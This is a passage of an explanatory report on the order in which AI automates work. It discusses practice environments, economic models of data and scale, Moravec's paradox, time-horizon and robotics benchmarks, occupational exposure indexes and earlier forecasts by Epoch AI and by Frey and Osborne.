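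The task also ends when the conversation does, so it doesn't cover delivery mistakes or whether Mei Davis shops there again. A company could add simulated parcels and fraudulent customers, but it would first need to find out from its records how often each kind of trouble occurs. Some gaps have already narrowed. A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, has a telecoms setting in which the simulated customer can also operate tools, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*.

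A shop also needs the agent to be right every time. GPT-4o, now long out of date, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single try, but only about 25% in all eight of eight tries. Many practice environments copy the real setting less well than this one does. A researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that there is "a large amount of useless bad environments", because people have AI write buggy imitations of websites.

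### Data as a by-product of work

Companies don't have to build all their data from scratch, since ordinary work produces more of it every day. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, turn this into an economic model that says which tasks AI takes over and how fast. In the model, either people or AI can do any task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. People are equally productive at every task. For AI, productivity at task $i$ depends on data:

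$$\text{productivity}_i = f_i \, A_i^{\eta}, \qquad A_i = \sum_j W_{ij} D_j$$

Here $D_j$ is the data from task $j$, which is the starting stock plus one unit for every unit of the task ever done. The weight $W_{ij}$ measures how useful data from task $j$ is for task $i$, so $A_i$ is the total useful data for task $i$. $f_i$ measures how well data turns into productivity, and could be higher for tasks that are easier to check. The exponent $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of data helps less than the last.

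Suppose a shop has 1,000 units of data on refunds and 4,000 on exchanges, and a unit of exchange data is half as useful for refunds as a unit of refund data. The shop then has the equivalent of 1,000 + 0.5 × 4,000 = 3,000 units of refund data. If $\eta$ is 0.2, a value Farboodi and colleagues use in their illustrations, tripling the data makes AI about 25% more productive at refunds, which may be enough to make AI cheaper than a clerk.

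When it is, automation expands to include refunds. It also expands while people are still doing the work, because their work produces data too. Farboodi and colleagues describe this as labour training its own replacement.

A group of tasks gains an early lead if it starts with more data and its tasks are useful to one another. Farboodi and colleagues call such a group the core, and give software and coding as an example. Work in the core produces data that improves the core but helps little with other tasks. The core can also delay progress on those tasks by attracting computing power and other capital. The researchers' formula implies that this happens only if the outputs of different tasks are fairly good substitutes for one another. If people need the outputs together, a more productive core frees capital for the other tasks.

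The last tasks are slow because of the diminishing returns. In the long run, the share of tasks that people still do shrinks in proportion to

$$t^{-\eta/(1-\eta)}$$

where $t$ is time. At $\eta = 0.2$ the exponent is −0.25, so halving the share takes 16 times as long. If people still did 4% of tasks after 20 years in this late phase, they would do 2% after 320. AI could do the remaining tasks, but people would do them more cheaply, given the limited supply of computing power.

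That result assumes that the stock of capital never grows, which is a poor description of the AI industry. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate, full automation arrives in finite time, without the slow tail. To show this, they had to treat all tasks as alike, so that version of the model doesn't predict which tasks are automated first. People could also stay ahead of automation for a while if new kinds of work appear faster than data about that work builds up.

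The model explains how an order could arise from data, but it can't show that the real order arises this way. Farboodi and colleagues assume that better algorithms and cheaper computing help AI equally at every task, so any differences between tasks must come from data. They also assume that data never goes out of date, but a shop's old refund records become misleading when it changes its refund rules.

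### When preparation pays

Even when data exist, using them to automate a task may cost more than it saves. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera and a trained model might do the checking, but they would save only about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

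The bakery is below what Svanberg and colleagues call the *minimum viable scale*, at which AI and people cost the same on average. In a simple version with a fixed cost $F$ for preparing the AI, a cost $c$ each time it does the task and a cost $h$ each time a person does, this scale is

$$N = \frac{F}{h - c}$$

If preparing an agent to handle refunds cost $100,000, and each refund cost $5 with a clerk and $1 with the agent, the shop would have to process 25,000 refunds with the agent to break even.

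*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds fixed costs of this kind into a model of the whole economy and applies it to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The paper projects that by 2035 computer vision will reach 23% of firms, which employ 60% of workers, so large firms adopt it first. Scale accounts for about 63% of the differences between tasks in how well AI competes with people. The paper's March 2026 draft put this at roughly three-quarters, so the exact share shouldn't carry much weight.

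Sharing a system lowers the scale that each firm needs. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimate that firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of tasks involving computer vision, measured by pay. The share rises sharply if one service can supply every firm that does the same task.

An AI company that trains a general-purpose model spreads the cost over all its customers. A shop that gives an existing model its refund policy as written instructions, as in τ-bench, may not have to train anything, though it still has to connect the model to its database and test it. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies at about $20,000 each and reuses them for later models, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. A few hundred would cost several million dollars, a small sum for a company of its size.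 When costs are shared this way, how early a task changes depends less on the size of the firm than on how common the task is. Work in spreadsheets and customer databases changes early because millions of people use the same few programs. A procedure that exists in only one company changes later, unless a model can learn it from instructions.

### What records leave out

A refund log may show that a clerk accepted a return a week after the deadline, but probably not that the clerk recognised a loyal customer or knew that the manager wants to avoid arguments in December. A model trained on the log gets the exception without the reason for it. Farboodi and colleagues cite a growing view among computer scientists that AI will need data containing this kind of know-how, which people gain only by doing the job.

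AI companies are trying to get data on how professionals work. Some have hired lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce examples, and OpenAI reportedly expects to train on recordings of how professionals work on their devices. Poor records are therefore a smaller obstacle in fields where the work is valuable enough to justify paying for new ones. However, screen recordings capture what people do better than why they do it. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, and missing context is one possible reason.

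In some fields, the best data doesn't exist until AI is already in use. Self-driving cars, for example, collect it by driving. Farboodi and colleagues account for this by assuming that AI is useless at a task until its data passes a threshold. At $\eta = 0.2$, a task with a bar twice as high needs 32 times as much data before AI becomes useful. Once AI is in use, each job it does adds more data. Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and can turn its users' data into new training tasks.

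The order in which fields change may therefore depend on where people can tolerate an imperfect system, as well as on what they have already recorded. A wrong refund costs a shop the price of a water bottle, and a clerk can approve each refund before the money goes out. A self-driving car's mistake can kill someone, so its developer must meet a much higher standard, or pay for a safety driver, before the car can gather data on public roads.

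## Whether difficulty for humans predicts the order

A much older explanation of the order is based on how hard tasks are for people, rather than on checks and records. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests and checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move was difficult or impossible. The idea that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for AI, and vice versa, is now called *Moravec's paradox*. If this is true in general, AI should master scientific research before it can fold laundry.

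Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have had something like a billion years to get good at seeing and moving, and people do both so well that they don't notice the difficulty. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and estimated that abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which would mean that mathematics feels hard mainly because people are bad at it.

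### Erdil's version

Age can't be the whole explanation, because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024), then a researcher at Epoch AI, kept the evolutionary idea, added conditions, and used it to predict which work AI would take over first. He calls his argument speculative.

Erdil begins with how much of the brain evolution could have designed. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so recording the strength of each in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. He puts the whole human genome at about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times too small. Genes can therefore set the brain's layout and how it learns, but experience has to set the individual connections. In AI terms, evolution designed the training procedure, and the weights are learned.

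Erdil then compares the computation used to train a brain and an AI system. A brain performs the equivalent of $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ arithmetic operations a second, and a person has lived about $10^9$ seconds by age 30, which gives $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ operations of training. Leading AI systems in 2024 were trained with at least that many operations and on far more data than a person learns from. People were still better at many things, so the brain must have better algorithms for them.

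Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be best at skills that are evolutionarily old and that made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when its neighbours are bad at it. Abstract reasoning is too recent for natural selection to have improved it much.

He also suggests that a skill is weakly optimised if there is a wide gap between typical and top performers who have trained for the same time. Nobody's genes give them a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but some people could easily be ten times as productive at mathematical research. People tend to call a skill easy when nearly everyone is about equally good at it, which would explain why the paradox is surprising.

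This is the weakest step. One reader objected that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained. Another replied that the best runners finish a marathon in about two hours and a walker in about nine, only 4.5 times as long. That reader argued that a random person given 4.5 times as long to think as the best chess players would still lose to them, except perhaps when both had only seconds. Running speed and chess results have no common scale, so it is hard to say which gap is wider. Erdil treats the gap as one signal among many.

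The last premise is that plentiful data can make up for weaker algorithms. Putting all this together, Erdil expected AI to automate four kinds of work relatively early, in part or in full:

- *The abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research.* The one obstacle he saw was a shortage of good data, which companies could pay people to produce or generate artificially.
- *Software engineering.* Programmers have published huge amounts of code.
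- *Art that needs no physical skill*, such as novels, music and digital images.
- *Parts of senior management that people can do remotely.* He expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them, because data is scarce and there are social and legal reasons to keep a person in charge.

He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. The obstacle is the dexterity and perception the work requires. Having to work in person isn't enough to protect a job, since teachers and pharmacists usually do too. Plumbing is a recent trade, but it relies on very old skills of hand and eye, so the argument has to be applied to the skills a job requires rather than to the job itself.

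In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) extended the idea to speed and cost. Computers do arithmetic perhaps billions of times faster than people and translate about 1,000 times faster, but they were less than ten times faster at multi-step web research. He concluded that AI would be comparatively slow and expensive when it first became able to do the things brains do well.

### Narayanan's objections

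The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox comes from which tasks researchers choose to study. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested the paradox by taking a sample of tasks and measuring how hard each one is for people and for AI.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
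| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers routinely solve tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as tic-tac-toe, but these attract little attention. Few serious researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, where they expect no progress. Ignoring these two groups leaves only tasks on which people and AI differ, which makes the paradox seem to hold.

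This weakens Moravec's rule more than Erdil's argument, because Erdil predicts from a skill's evolutionary history and agrees that difficulty for people is a poor guide by itself. The order in which fields change also depends mainly on paid work, which includes stock-picking but not tic-tac-toe. Still, Erdil never tested his version on a sample of paid tasks either.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec admired programs such as STRIPS, which could work out how to stack blocks in the 1970s, but such programs failed outside narrow settings with complete rules. Reasoning about the open world takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for AI. Narayanan suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without the evolutionarily older ones. His historical examples are mostly programs with hand-written rules, so they are weaker evidence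 about models that have learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text.

Like Wei and Ord, he points to how well AI's work can be checked, which he offers as an alternative to a biological explanation. AI gets an immediate and accurate result for each of millions of chess games, but not for millions of legal arguments. He adds that medical reasoning can't go far beyond existing medical knowledge.

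This disagreement is better tested on tasks where the two explanations lead to different predictions than on mathematics and software, which are both recent skills and easy to check. Writing a novel is a recent skill with no good check, so Erdil expects AI to manage it early, while someone who thinks progress depends on easy checking expects it late. The predictions are reversed for putting a cup on a shelf, which uses ancient skills but which a simulator can check at once.

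### Time horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared several kinds of work on roughly the same scale. Software, competition mathematics and science questions all had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more that doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs and websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter.

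They were growing about as fast, though. At one doubling every four months, a field whose horizon is 50 times shorter needs 5.6 doublings, or about 22 months, to reach the other's current level, which fits METR's estimate of a two-year lag. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, at only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months.

Computer use and driving both need good vision, which seems to give Moravec some support. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a test that agents work through from screenshots, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, where poor vision can't be the explanation because agents could read the underlying structure of a web page and didn't have to find anything by eye.

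Driving is also a special case, because METR used a separate method for it and looked at one company's system. By January 2026, Narayanan considered self-driving cars much safer than human drivers, although Waymo had begun testing on public roads more than 15 years earlier. The high safety standard for driving probably explains some of that delay.

METR warned that the result for any single benchmark was noisy, and that people may build benchmarks mainly for skills that are about to improve. Nearly all the benchmarks METR used were also easy to score, like those Wei relied on.

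The figures are also old. In March 2025 the best agents had horizons of roughly two minutes on visual computer use. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed that the model could do anything a person can do on a computer. It also published videos of the model formatting legal documents and navigating a Texas government website (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). OpenAI chose the videos and they don't give a success rate, but they show work far beyond a two-minute horizon.

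### What models still fail to see

The best current evidence for Moravec comes from tests of vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer correctly on every repeated attempt and close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

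Narayanan's complaint about selection applies almost perfectly here. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if people would find it easy, at least one of five models got it wrong, and the failure looked absurd. A test built that way can't show that tasks people find easy are generally hard for AI. The 73% figure is more informative because the text questions went through the same filter, but it also depends on how many of the questions had pictures.

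*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks according to their cause. In 53%, the model misjudged something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced, and in 41% it missed something that the picture only implied. Only 5% were failures of logic. In one example, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 looked at a photograph of a library shelf and answered, on all three attempts, that two more books wouldn't fit. Elorian, a company that helped build the test, says in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) that the shelf had gaps for them. Moravec would have expected this pattern, although a test of visual intuition offers few chances for failures of logic.

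Vision, too, is made up of separate skills, and *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first or tied for first in 14 of them, but another model, Qwen-3.8-Max, was better at perceiving colour. Before Astra was added to the test, there were 461 questions, out of 2,876, that none of the eight models answered correctly in any of the three runs.

### Robots since September 2026

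Robots must combine vision and movement, so Moravec and Erdil would both expect them to come late. They did, but they have recently been catching up very fast.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot-control systems by their odds of beating an older system called π0. The leading system's odds grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and then more than ninefold in three months. On precision tasks, the odds showed no measurable improvement for a year and then rose 21-fold. Playground sells robot evaluations, and a robot's odds against an old system can rise sharply while it still fails often. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time also rose, from 25% to 43%.

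The two leading systems for controlling robots are now general-purpose language models, not systems designed specifically for robots. Williams says GPT-6 Astra's skill at making 3D models led people to wonder whether it could control robots. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five iterations it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

AI models are quickly getting better at operating physical robots, but they are still unreliable. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, giving them 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

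Physical work can have a practice environment too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controls a humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then works in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

The highest figure comes from a much narrower job. Humanoid robots sorted metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, using Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 and a second model that kept track of the overall task. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that they succeeded 96% of the time. The test was a proof of concept, and Google didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the speed of the line, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini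 Robotics 2.5* (2026). Without those numbers, the success rate doesn't show whether the robots would be worth using on the line.

Erdil's argument looks strongest on speed and cost. Playground finds that robots are still slow and that the smartest systems cost the most. It projects that if progress continues at the same rate as since September, the best system will within a year finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark, in minutes and for about $12 each. That is half an hour's pay for a person earning $24 an hour.

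### How Erdil's predictions have done

Software engineering is his clearest success, but it was also the easiest to predict. Time horizons on software tasks had been growing exponentially since 2019, so extending that trend would have given the same answer without any evolutionary biology.

He was right about mathematics, where AI has since helped prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. His prediction has held only partly for other research, because models are still weaker at open-ended work such as designing new tests of AI.

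Art would be the most revealing case because it separates Erdil's explanation from Narayanan's, but the evidence on it is thin. Demand for early-career writers has weakened, which fits Erdil's view. But most paid writing isn't novels, and developers have trained models on readers' preferences, which provide a rough check. The Stockholm café that lost most of its money under an AI manager is a poor test of Erdil's view on management, because he expected AI to help senior managers, not to run small businesses alone.

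Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons have held out, as he expected, and a robot that fails more than half of XDOF's tasks isn't close to repairing a gearbox. But how long ago a skill evolved is a poor guide to how much longer these jobs will hold out. Robots made no progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then improved by November because the general-purpose models had changed. Physical work may therefore follow desk work sooner than an evolutionary argument would suggest.

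## Rankings of occupations and sciences made in advance

Erdil's predictions covered a few broad kinds of work, but economists and AI researchers have scored almost every US occupation, using written rules that others can reapply. The oldest ranking discussed here dates from 2013, long enough ago for some of its predictions to have gone wrong.

### How an exposure index is built

An *exposure index* estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The best-known indexes start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in roughly 900 occupations. A person or a language model scores each task following written instructions, and the occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

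The most widely cited index comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Their raters judged whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model can do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software built around it, and 0 if it can't do it at all. Suppose an occupation has five tasks. The model alone is enough for two of them, needs extra software for another two and can't help with the last. The occupation's score is

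$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0}{5} = 0.6$$

The score would be 0.4 if the tasks that need extra software counted as zero, and 0.8 if they counted in full. Eloundou and colleagues calculated all three versions, but most later work uses β, which counts those tasks as half. Their main result, as recounted in *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), was that about 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

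Halving the time a task takes is much less than doing the whole task, and a high score doesn't mean that anyone uses AI for it. Still, the scores are somewhat related to use. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), tasks with a score of 1 made up 68% of the observed use of Claude, and tasks with a score of 0 made up only 3%. But Claude's users aren't representative of all workers. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample and found that exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the variation in use. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers used generative AI, so people doing very similar work often differed in whether they used it.

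### Scoring what AI could learn

Eloundou and colleagues rated what models could do in early 2023. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) instead rates how feasible it would be to train a model on each task by reinforcement learning. Its RL Feasibility Index covers 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations and is the closest anyone has come to quantifying the premises about easy checking and digital work.

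The rater is a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It first decides whether a task requires substantial physical interaction with the world. If so, the task scores zero, as 44% of tasks do. Otherwise, the model gives the task eight scores from 1 to 10, and the index rescales their mean so that all ones gives 0 and all tens gives 100:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{mean} - 1}{9} \times 100$$

Here are two invented tasks. In one, a payroll clerk works out wages from timesheets. In the other, a physicist proposes a new experiment.

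| What is scored | What earns a high score | Payroll | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 9 | 3 |
| Simulation | A digital copy of the setting is cheap and faithful | 9 | 2 |
| Information | Everything relevant is in structured digital form | 8 | 4 |
| Variety | Each instance is alike and needs narrow knowledge | 6 | 3 |
| Depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 7 | 3 |
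| Feedback | It comes quickly and in detail | 8 | 2 |
| Tools | A program can operate them directly | 9 | 7 |
| Output | The product can be graded by itself | 9 | 6 |
| **Mean** | | **8.125** | **3.75** |
| **Index** | | **79.2** | **30.6** |

The proposal scores well on tools and output because it is a document, but badly on feedback because nobody knows how good the proposed experiment is until someone runs it.

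An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by how important each task is to the job. Physical work can lower the score considerably. Suppose half of a laboratory scientist's tasks are manual and score 0, while the other half average 60. If all the tasks are equally important, the occupation scores 30, about the same as the average of 29 for all occupations.

The eight scores count equally, which is questionable. A task that scored 1 on verification and 9 on everything else would get 77.8, more than the average for any occupation, even though it would be very hard to train AI on a task without a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call reinforcement learning impractical without a setting that can be simulated, yet simulation also gets only an eighth of the weight. Such lopsided tasks are probably rare, because the scores mostly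 rise and fall together, with access to tools the main exception, and a single common factor accounts for 69% of their variation.

Data entry keyers come first, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical occupations average 56.1, office and administrative support 53.2, and business and finance 50.4. Construction has the lowest average, at 7.6.

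Software and record-based office work therefore rank where the four-premise argument implies they should. This isn't independent support for the argument, because the index is based on the assumption that AI will improve most where reinforcement learning is easiest. The ranking is still an answer to anyone who accepts the general premises but doubts that office work meets the conditions. The index is less informative about mathematics because it groups mathematicians with a much larger number of computing jobs.

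### Where science falls

Scientists rank lower on RL feasibility than their general exposure to AI would suggest. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared each occupation's score on their RL feasibility index with its score on β, the measure of general exposure. Half of the occupations above the median on β but below the median on RL feasibility are in science or health care. They include microbiologists, biochemists and chemical technicians, largely because their laboratory work scores zero on the index.

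Even when only digital tasks count, physicists, biochemists, medical scientists, editors and writers have above-median exposure but below-median RL feasibility. A language model can save these people time, but the results of their work are often hard to verify or simulate.

The low scores count against the claim that scientific research in general will change early because its results are easy to check. They count less against the claim that data-rich sciences will change early, because the index leaves out models that learn to predict directly from records, such as AI weather forecasting models. A specialised model of that kind can transform one step of a science without being able to do a scientist's job.

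Railway conductors, air traffic controllers and power plant operators score low on β because they do little writing, but high on the index because their instruments give immediate feedback and simulators can reproduce much of the work. Companies may still be slow to let an AI system run a nuclear reactor. The index measures where training is feasible, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink expect wages, costs and legal constraints to determine when automation happens.

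Over all tasks, the RL Feasibility Index and β have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise in perfect step and 0 means they have no linear relationship. With the physical tasks removed, the correlation falls to 0.38, or to −0.10 if people rather than GPT-4 supply the β ratings. Most of the original agreement came from both indexes giving low scores to jobs such as stonemasonry and dishwashing, which few people expected AI to affect first. The indexes agree much less on the harder question of how to rank desk jobs.

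The fall probably exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. The second comparison gives a logger with two or three digital tasks as much weight as a programmer with twenty, and an average over so few tasks is unreliable. But physicists and writers have many digital tasks, so this can't explain the whole difference.

### When the raters disagree

Using a language model as the rater creates another problem, because different models produce different ratings. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) the same tasks and the instructions from Eloundou and colleagues. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across models, and agreement on task labels was as low as 57%.

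AI models can give very different estimates of the same job's exposure. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists were 10% exposed according to GPT-4, just over 50% according to GPT-5 and 80% according to Claude. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* adds that one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51% that way.

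Some of the increase since GPT-4 may be real, because a newer model can speed up more tasks. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 all came out in the same year, so progress can't explain why they differ so much. Yin, Vu and Persico consider the method circular because it uses a technology to measure its own reach. Lund and colleagues point out that the models disagree most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work, and least about purely physical and purely linguistic work.

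The choice of rater can also reverse a study's conclusion. Yin, Vu and Persico compared counties with more and less exposed workforces, using the same employment data but ratings from different models. With one model's ratings, they found that exposure significantly reduced employment, but with another's they found a slight increase that could have been due to chance. One remedy is to use many raters and account for their disagreement in the final estimate, as *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) does for British jobs with nine models from three companies.

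The RL Feasibility Index looks much more stable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and the occupation scores from any two of the three models correlated at about 0.97. The correlations for single tasks were 0.87 to 0.90. All three models ranked computer and mathematical work first and construction last.

The test for physical work inflates these figures too, however. The 56.1% of tasks that pass it average 52.0, and the rest score zero. The variance due to passing or failing is therefore

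$$0.561 \times 0.439 \times 52.0^2 \approx 666$$

The total variance of the task scores is $28.9^2 \approx 835$, so the yes-or-no decision accounts for about 80% of it. If two raters had the same spread of scores and agreed perfectly on which tasks are physical but on nothing else, their scores would have a correlation of about 0.8. The actual task correlations are higher, so the models' scores must also agree somewhat on desk work, though less closely than a correlation of 0.97 suggests.

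Employment records offer a way to check exposure scores without relying on one model's rating of another. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll data and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. This suggests that the scores identify jobs AI affects, but *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that exposed jobs were already declining before ChatGPT's release, so the scores may partly identify jobs that were declining for other reasons.

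Lund and colleagues also describe a 2025 analysis of exposure scores from the previous decade. Some scores were negatively correlated with each other, and no single score predicted unemployment risk well. A weighted combination of five did better, explaining about 30% of the variation between occupations. The combination is useful for deciding whom to help, but an occupation's exact rank on any one list doesn't mean much.

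### Epoch AI's forecast for four fields

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, rated four obstacles to using AI in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction, rather than scoring occupations. A tick means people can probably overcome the obstacle or work around it, and a cross means it could prevent adoption. Two ticks or two crosses indicate more confidence, and a question mark means the answer was unclear.

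| | Reliability | Fitting into the workflow | Cost | Specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ |
| Mathematics | ✓ | ? | ✓✓ | ✓ |
| Biology: predicting molecules | ✗✗ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✗✗ |
| Biology: desk research | ✗ | ✓ | ✓✓ | ✓ |
| Weather prediction | ? | ✓✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Software has the best ratings because programmers can check results quickly, mistakes usually do little harm, and new data is easy to generate. Progress in software in 2026 was at least as fast as Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI projected that in 2027 AI would solve a benchmark of research engineering problems that each take about eight hours. By late 2026 the best systems could already do software tasks of that length. Epoch AI was unsure whether open-ended projects would still need human supervision, and models remain weaker at these projects.

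The ratings for predicting molecules show that unreliable AI can still be useful. Biologists already use AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, although they often need an experiment to tell when a prediction is wrong. Predictions that narrow down which experiments to run can save months even if some are wrong. Being able to check answers easily therefore seems to matter less for adoption when the alternative to an unchecked answer is slow and expensive.

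Epoch AI expected clinical trials to delay the benefits of such research, and thought AI's contributions were unlikely to lead to approved drugs by 2030. That forecast has held so far, but it could prove wrong in early 2027 if US regulators approve zasocitinib and people agree to count it as an AI drug.

Weather is a poor test of the forecast because most of the change had already happened. By September 2025, AI systems were in use at scale and beat traditional forecasts of temperature, wind and other main variables by 10% to 30%. One of these systems, GenCast, could produce a forecast in eight minutes on a single chip, while the leading traditional methods needed hours on a supercomputer. Epoch AI expected further gains to depend on collecting more data and on predicting rare events such as hurricanes.

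AI advanced much faster in mathematics than expected. Epoch AI thought that AI could solve FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems whose answers a program can check, as early as 2027. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026, according to QbitAI. Epoch AI also thought it plausible but uncertain that AI would prove substantial theorems on its own before 2030. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the community of the Lean proof assistant certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

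One reason for the miss is that Epoch AI extended past trends in benchmark scores, and had no such trend for proving new theorems. It also gave mathematics a question mark for workflow because mathematicians might have to start writing proofs in a form that a computer can check, which could take a lot of extra work. AI tools can now do some of this work, as they did for the three-dimensional Kakeya proof. The results so far concern what AI can do in mathematics, so Epoch AI's question about how mathematicians will change the way they work is still open.

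### Frey and Osborne's predictions

The best-known ranking from before language models is in Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). The paper estimated how likely it was that computers would become able to do each of 702 occupations, and concluded that about 47% of US employment was at high risk over the next decade or two.

*Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) explains that the researchers labelled only 70 of the occupations by hand, as either automatable or not. A statistical model then gave every other occupation a probability of being automatable, based on how closely it resembled the labelled ones. "High risk" meant a probability above 70%, and "low risk" meant one below 30%. Even for the 70 labelled jobs, the model's results didn't always match the labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* gives the examples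 of surveyors and judicial law clerks, which the researchers had labelled as automatable.

Frey and Osborne put telemarketers in the high-risk group. Software developers, mathematicians and writers were all in the low-risk group.

The low-risk ratings for software, mathematics and writing jobs were badly wrong about what AI would be able to do. AI has advanced further in software than in almost any other kind of work, it has helped settle a famous problem in mathematics, and demand for early-career writers has weakened. The ratings look much better as a forecast of which whole jobs would disappear, since employers still pay people to do all three. Judging them this way is fairer to Frey and Osborne, who labelled jobs rather than tasks. The two decades their forecast covers also don't end until 2033.

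Frey and Osborne's rating for telemarketers looks right, but partly for the wrong reason. They thought that what computers could do depended on whether a programmer could write rules for every situation, and a sales script comes close to that. The AI systems that can now hold a conversation learned from examples instead. It is hard to tell how many telemarketing jobs AI has replaced, because the number of jobs would fall anyway if people stopped answering calls from strangers.

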